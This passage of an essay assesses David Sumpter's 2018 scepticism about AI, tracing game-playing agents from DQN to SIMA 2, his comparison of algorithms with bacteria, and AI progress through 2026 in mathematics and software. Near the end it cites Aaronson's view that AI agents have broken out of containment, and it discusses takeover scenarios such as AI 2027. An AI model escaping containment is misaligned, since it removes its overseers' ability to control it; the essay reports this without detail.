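The DQN also had to learn each game from scratch, using a new network that began with random weights. Gibney writes that after mastering one game it was no better at tackling the next. Continuing with the old network would not have solved the problem, because adjusting its weights for a second game tends to overwrite what the network learned from the first. So although the same learning method could master many games, no single trained network could play them all. In February 2015, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis told reporters that by some ways of thinking the program wasn't even as smart as a toddler, because it couldn't carry experience from one situation to another or grasp abstract concepts. He nevertheless called it "the first rung of the ladder". Sumpter was less hopeful in 2018, when he doubted that the methods would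 soon change.

### From Go to all 57 Atari games

DeepMind's next famous program, AlphaGo, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Lee's only win depended on his 78th move in the fourth game, which fans soon named the Touch of God, according to the London Review of Books (2016). AlphaGo first learned from human games. Its successor AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues presented in December 2017, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go entirely by playing against itself. In 100 chess games against Stockfish, one of the best conventional programs, it won 28 and drew the rest.

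A game of Go often lasts more than 200 moves and has no score until the end, so delayed reward alone can't explain the DQN's failure at *Montezuma's Revenge*. Unlike the DQN, AlphaZero knew the rules, so it could search through possible continuations before it moved. It also learned by playing Go against itself, and because one side always wins, even clumsy early games gave it something to learn from. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each of the three games, and the one that mastered chess couldn't play Go. AlphaZero was already public when *Outnumbered* appeared, and it left Sumpter's doubts about general intelligence largely intact.

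The Atari failures lasted until 2020. Wooldridge (2020), in *The Road to Conscious Machines*, still listed rewards that come long after the actions that earn them among the main concerns of such research. That same year, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in an enlarged Atari collection, as Payne (2021) notes in *I, Warbot*. Its designers added an internal reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, which encouraged exploration before the program had scored a point. They also gave it a memory of earlier screens and a controller that learned, for each game, how much to explore and how far ahead to look. With the discount factor at its maximum of 0.9999, a reward half a minute away keeps about 96% of its value.

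Agent57 dealt successfully with distant rewards through changes to the method as well as more computing power. But it needed nearly 80 billion frames, or more than 40 years of play at normal speed, to pass the human benchmark in every game. That benchmark is far below the records set by the best players, and Agent57 still learned each game with a new network.

Other researchers reduced the amount of practice needed. DeepMind's MuZero learned its own model of how a game responds to each action, so it could plan ahead without being told the rules. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues built on it to make EfficientZero, which had only two hours of play per game, about as much as the human tester. Its median score across 26 Atari games was 109% of the human level. Those games don't include *Montezuma's Revenge*, but the result shows that neural networks don't always need vastly more practice than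 people.

### One network for many games

Getting skills to carry over from one game to another required a different kind of training. In 2021 DeepMind trained agents on about 700,000 games in a simulated three-dimensional world, with changing landscapes and goals. Because the agents met a new game every few minutes, they couldn't rely on memorising one. The forum post *DeepMind: Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* quotes the company's announcement, which said that its agent succeeded at tasks it hadn't met in training, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, and experimented when it didn't know what to do. The new games shared their physics and many of their objects with the old ones, so the agent was transferring skills between similar games.

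In November 2025 DeepMind introduced SIMA 2, a single agent that plays many commercial 3D games by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. Its core is Gemini, Google's language model, which DeepMind trained further on recordings of people playing. Users tell SIMA 2 what to do in ordinary language. According to DeepMind, it can carry out instructions in games it has never seen, and can apply what it learned about mining in one game to harvesting in another. It can also practise in a new game on tasks that Gemini sets and scores. DeepMind acknowledges that the agent still struggles with very long tasks and remembers only a short stretch of play.

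The language model supplies much of what the DQN lacked in Kumaran and Hassabis's comparison. Gemini has learned from human writing and pictures what keys, ladders and doors are for, so SIMA 2 doesn't have to discover this by pressing buttons. Human writing is also the source of the prejudices in word embeddings. Sumpter could still say that the program consists of layers of weighted sums, adjusted a little at a time, much as in his student days. But developers had greatly changed the data and the amount of training, and he had given no reason to think that the old limits would still apply. In 2015, Walsh had similarly doubted whether deep learning would be good at high-level reasoning such as proving difficult theorems, which AI systems now do.

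Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at New York University, is less impressed by the progress in games. In a paper described in NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, he and his colleagues argue that most of the famous systems were finely tuned to one game and can collapse if its rules or appearance change slightly. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes them as expecting "almost certain failure" when a language model faces an unfamiliar game. Another summary, NYU Tandon's *Humans Can Still Beat AI at Video Games*, reports that people learn unfamiliar games far faster than any AI model.

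EfficientZero is a counterexample to that last claim if the claim covers simple Atari games, but the argument is stronger for games that take a person many hours to learn. SIMA 2 doesn't refute it, because DeepMind has mainly reported success at following instructions, such as collecting wood in an unknown game. This is much easier than working out how to win. The criticism of language models is more open to doubt, because it depends on which models the researchers had in mind, and language models have improved quickly.

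## The comparison with bacteria and the forecast about superhuman AI

In chapter 17, "The bacterial brain", Sumpter looks for a living thing that the AI of 2018 could match. In his review of *Outnumbered*, Brian Clegg says Sumpter starts with humans, whom the programs clearly can't match, then moves down to dogs and bees, which are also too clever for them. The programs struggle even to match an advanced bacterium. Clegg found much of the book dry but loved this part. In a November 2018 interview with Uppsala University, Sumpter placed algorithms slightly lower, "just below" a bacterium.

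He explained in the interview why bees rank higher. Researchers in Britain had taught a bumblebee to push a ball into a goal by rewarding it with food, and a second bee that had watched could then score too. He said insects can learn from each other in a way that algorithms and robots cannot. Olli Loukola and colleagues at Queen Mary University of London published the experiment in *Science* in 2017. The trained bee moved the farthest of three balls, but most of the bees that watched later used the nearest one, which suggests that they had grasped the purpose of the task and weren't just copying movements.

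Sumpter ranked bacteria above algorithms because, he said, *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut, knows what food to look for. Three years before his book, a writer in Salon (2015) had called IBM's *Jeopardy!* champion Watson a "moron" compared with *E. coli*. That writer was judging by autonomy, and Sumpter's remark about food makes most sense if he was too.

### How *E. coli* finds food

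An *E. coli* cell is about 2 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) long and 0.5 wide. In a blog post that draws on Dennis Bray's book *Wetware*, Oxbury compares its width to the size of a single synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. Yet the cell processes information and has a short-term memory.

The bacterium swims by rotating long filaments. When they all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that drives the cell forward in a fairly straight run. When one or more turn clockwise, the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then sets off again at an average of about 60 degrees from its old course. The cell can't control its new direction, but it can delay the next tumble when conditions are improving.

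Some invented round numbers show why this works. Suppose that the concentration of a nutrient rises by 1 unit for every 10 micrometres to the right, and that the cell swims at 20 micrometres a second. At any moment the concentrations at its two ends differ by at most 0.2 units, too little to detect reliably when molecules arrive at random. After a second of swimming, the difference between the old and new positions is 2 units, ten times as much. Starting at 100 units, the cell behaves as follows:

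- **Swimming right:** the concentration rises to 102 after one second, so the cell puts off tumbling. Its runs in this direction last 1.5 seconds on average and cover 30 micrometres.
- **Swimming left:** the concentration falls to 98, so the cell tumbles at its usual rate. These runs last 1 second on average and cover 20 micrometres.

If the cell runs right and left equally often, a run in each direction plus the two tumbles that follow takes 2.7 seconds and moves it 10 micrometres to the right overall. It therefore drifts towards the food at about 3.7 micrometres a second, nearly a fifth of its swimming speed, without any map of its surroundings.

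To make the comparison, the cell keeps a chemical record of the recent past. When more nutrient molecules bind to its receptors, the receptors reduce the signal that makes the filaments turn clockwise. Enzymes then add small chemical tags to the receptors, which gradually brings the signal back to normal. Because the number of tags lags behind the concentration, it reflects conditions a few seconds earlier. The cell responds to the difference between the present concentration and this record. DeepMind's DQN also needed information about the recent past, so it used several successive screens.

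Some biologists use bacteria as a model of thinking. Lyon (2015) describes how the biochemist Daniel Koshland studied their search for food to learn about behaviour in general, and how Bray compared the cell to a parallel distributed processing network, a kind of neural network. Sumpter was therefore right that bacteria are cleverer than most people assume. But if a bacterium resembles a neural network, it is harder to see what it has that such a program must lack.

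### Survival and performance

A programmer can write the steering rule in a few lines, so the rule can't be what sets bacteria apart. Around 1949 the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built small wheeled robots in Bristol that steered towards light and could return to a hutch to recharge their batteries. If looking for the right food were enough to match a bacterium, machines would have done so some seventy years before the book.

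A better argument for Sumpter's ranking is that a bacterium pursues its own needs, whereas the DQN pursued points because DeepMind had made them its reward. But evolution gave the bacterium its goal too, since cells that failed to find food left few descendants, so the difference is less sharp than it seems. Unlike a game-playing program, the cell can keep itself alive and make a copy of itself out of sugar and salts, though this remarkable ability depends at least as much on chemistry as on intelligence.

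Ranking systems by what they can do gives a different result. In 2018 AlphaZero played better chess than any person, and bacteria can't play chess. Sumpter used both standards in the Uppsala University interview. He said that algorithms and people were about equally reliable at making assessments and assumptions about the future, and that algorithms did no better than "some random person". A few answers later he placed algorithms below *E. coli*, which is compatible with his earlier remark only because he was using a different standard.

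His claim about social learning also needs qualifying. Programs could already learn from others. AlphaGo, for example, had begun by learning from about 30 million positions in games between human players. But programs usually needed vastly more examples than a bee, so the comparison was a good observation about how efficiently machines learned in 2018.

In a 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so animals and machines cannot be ranked in a single order. A squirrel, for instance, can remember where it hid thousands of nuts. Kelly was as sceptical as Sumpter about superhuman AI, but his argument also undermines Sumpter's ranking.

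Kelly's objection still allows some comparisons. If one system is better than another on every dimension, it ranks higher no matter how much weight each dimension gets. But a bacterium and AlphaZero each do things that the other can't, so their ranking depends entirely on the weights. For the same reason, a machine can have large effects just by outdoing people at particular work, such as programming or research, even if it doesn't rank high on a general scale of intelligence.

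### From a low rank to a long wait

Sumpter calls his last chapter "Back to reality", and his stated conclusions are more moderate than the comparison with bacteria suggests. In the published excerpt, he says general AI is an open question in reply to a party guest who had heard that within 20 years a computer with human-like intelligence would decide to turn everyone into paper clips. He writes that visiting Google while researching the book left him afraid of the future, but that a year of examining the evidence calmed him. The biggest risk he found was that people would stop thinking rationally about algorithms and get "carried away in science fiction scenarios". He ends the excerpt by saying that people control the algorithms "for now at least".

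In the November 2018 interview, Sumpter doubted that AI would take over within the next century. That is the only timescale, as the excerpt contains no date for general AI. *Outnumbered by algorithms*, a short Uppsala University article that quotes him, describes the development of algorithms as still in its infancy and far from comparable to human intelligence.

Even if machines have not yet reached the level of a bacterium, superhuman AI may not be a century or more away. Inferring that it is assumes that the levels of intelligence in between are evenly spaced and that engineers have to reach them in order, and there are good reasons to doubt both.

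Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!*, thinks people exaggerate the distance between a "village idiot" and Einstein. He sees them as almost level on a scale of all possible minds, and a mouse would find both unfathomably clever. Nick Bostrom adds that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", because the first species to start one had no need to be any cleverer. If they are right, a machine could quickly go from well below human ability to well above it.

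The history of life supports the point about spacing. Bacteria have existed for about four billion years, while the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split roughly seven million years ago. The whole difference between a chimpanzee and Einstein arose in the last 0.2% of that time. Lyon notes that Karl Popper went further and said, only slightly tongue-in-cheek, that there is just one step from the amoeba to Einstein in the evolution of problem-solving.

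Engineers haven't developed abilities in the order evolution did, either. The online *Superintelligence Reading Group* summarises Bostrom's observation that tasks people find intellectually demanding, such as board games, turned out to be easy for AI, while tasks that seem easy, such as identifying objects, turned out to be hard. A program might therefore do a mathematician's work before it can do a bee's, which is a strong objection to any forecast based on comparing AI with a bee.

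These arguments show that a low rank doesn't imply a long wait for superhuman AI, but not that the wait will be short. Häggström made the same kind of point in 2013, when he argued that a much harder achievement need not be much less probable. Sumpter's scepticism was not unusual. According to How We Get To Next, a survey by Bostrom found that most AI researchers expected superhuman AI to be at least 50 years away.

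### What has happened since

Sumpter's forecast is about the next century, so nobody can finally settle it before 2118. But he also doubted that AI methods would soon change, so his readers would have expected slow progress, and that expectation can already be compared with what happened.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

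In August 2025 Todd estimated that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Although this was more optimistic than most forecasts, AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

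Forecasts about unsolved problems were even further off. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median estimate was that AI would not solve something like a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium problems in mathematics. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, 21 months after the survey, though formally validating the result could take several years. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

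The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859 after he found a link between the irregular pattern of the prime numbers and the zeta function (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof "working with Claude", the company's language model. He released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a computer system that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before.

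The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the correct statement, and several separately written programs checked the reasoning.

Alpöge's part in the work matters for Sumpter's question. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that an expert repeatedly guided Claude over several months. The proof therefore shows what a person and a language model can do together more clearly than what the model can do alone. OpenAI's release of 377 mathematical results in October is better evidence of independence, because most of them came from a single prompt. People also still have work to do on the Riemann proof. Alpöge published no humanly readable paper, since the written versions ran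 to more than 250,000 pages, and the computer checks don't explain why the hypothesis is true.

Claude models do other kinds of work besides mathematics, whereas AlphaZero was superhuman at chess, shogi and Go but could do nothing else. This matters because mathematics could be seen as just another game, in which a computer can check every move. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert and estimates the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that this figure was about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had already put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, though the plausible range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test contained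 few tasks that long.

Software and mathematics are still only part of what people do, but a single language model can attempt both, along with translation, medical questions and poetry. DeepMind had to train a new network for every Atari game. Language models are much closer to general intelligence than anything Sumpter could examine in 2018. The economic effects of AI are less dramatic. Todd had expected it to have no large effect on total output or employment by now, and thinks he was right.

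Science fiction scenarios have also been more accurate than Sumpter's warning would suggest. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes AI systems that speed up AI research until they far surpass people. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the story, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. That estimate comes from the group that wrote the story, and it covers only the early part, before the superhuman machines arrive. Even so, taking the scenario seriously would have given someone a better idea of 2026 than dismissing it as fiction.

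In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) writes that many computer scientists used to say they would start to worry about an AI takeover when AI agents broke out of containment and solved major mathematical problems. He thinks this has now happened, and he has no patience with sceptics who respond by naming some new achievement that would change their minds. Sumpter didn't do this, but his comparison has a related weakness. If the test is whether a machine can feed itself, progress in mathematics or programming would never move it past a bacterium. A system could therefore become very powerful, and possibly dangerous, while ranking no higher than a bacterium.

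### Sumpter's later work

Sumpter continued to write about mathematics for a general audience. *The Ten Equations That Rule the World* (2020) is about formulas used in fields such as betting, advertising and machine learning. In *Four Ways of Thinking* (2023), he distinguishes statistical, interactive, chaotic and complex thinking.

He has also worked with language models. He is a co-author of a paper on turning numbers into readable prose, Caut, Rouillard and colleagues (2025), in *Representing data in words*. One of its examples is the footballer Harry Kane. The researchers first calculate how far he is from the average forward on each measure:

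z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is Kane's figure, μ is the average and σ is the standard deviation. His score for goals is 2.04. Anything above 1.5 counts as "outstanding", so a simple program writes that he was outstanding in goals. His score for passes into the final third of the pitch is −0.66, which counts as "below average". The researchers give these plain sentences to a language model, together with background knowledge about football and a few examples of good summaries, and ask it to write a short scouting report. They call the result a "wordalisation".

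They tested the method with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the model received only the raw statistics, 50% of its texts contained conclusions that the data didn't support. The full method reduced this to 18%. The same model wrote and judged the texts, so the improvement is more informative than the exact percentages. Newer models may make fewer mistakes.

Caut and colleagues found that the examples of good summaries were essential. Given a handful, the model followed their pattern when it described a different player. In 2018 Sumpter had said that insects could learn from each other in a way that algorithms could not, but this use of examples is fairly close to what the watching bumblebee did. The bee remembers its new skill, however, while the researchers have to supply the examples again with each request. Caut and colleagues also credit language models with "impressive mathematical and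 reasoning capabilities", which is hard to reconcile with intelligence below that of a bacterium. That judgement is about the models of 2025, though, and has no direct bearing on Sumpter's forecast for the next century.

In an online session for FIFA in May 2026, Sumpter described six years of work with the Swedish club Hammarby, where his analysis influenced the choice of head coach, transfers and tactics (Sumpter, 2026, *David Sumpter on football analytics and artificial intelligence*). He also showed how clubs in four countries used AI to identify possible signings and predict their performance. "With AI, anyone can find a Florian Wirtz," he said, referring to the German international. According to FIFA's summary, the systems should help qualified scouts assess more players, without replacing them. He had taken a similar view in *Outnumbered*, where he praised a data scientist at a British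 government department for combining algorithms with his colleagues' judgement.
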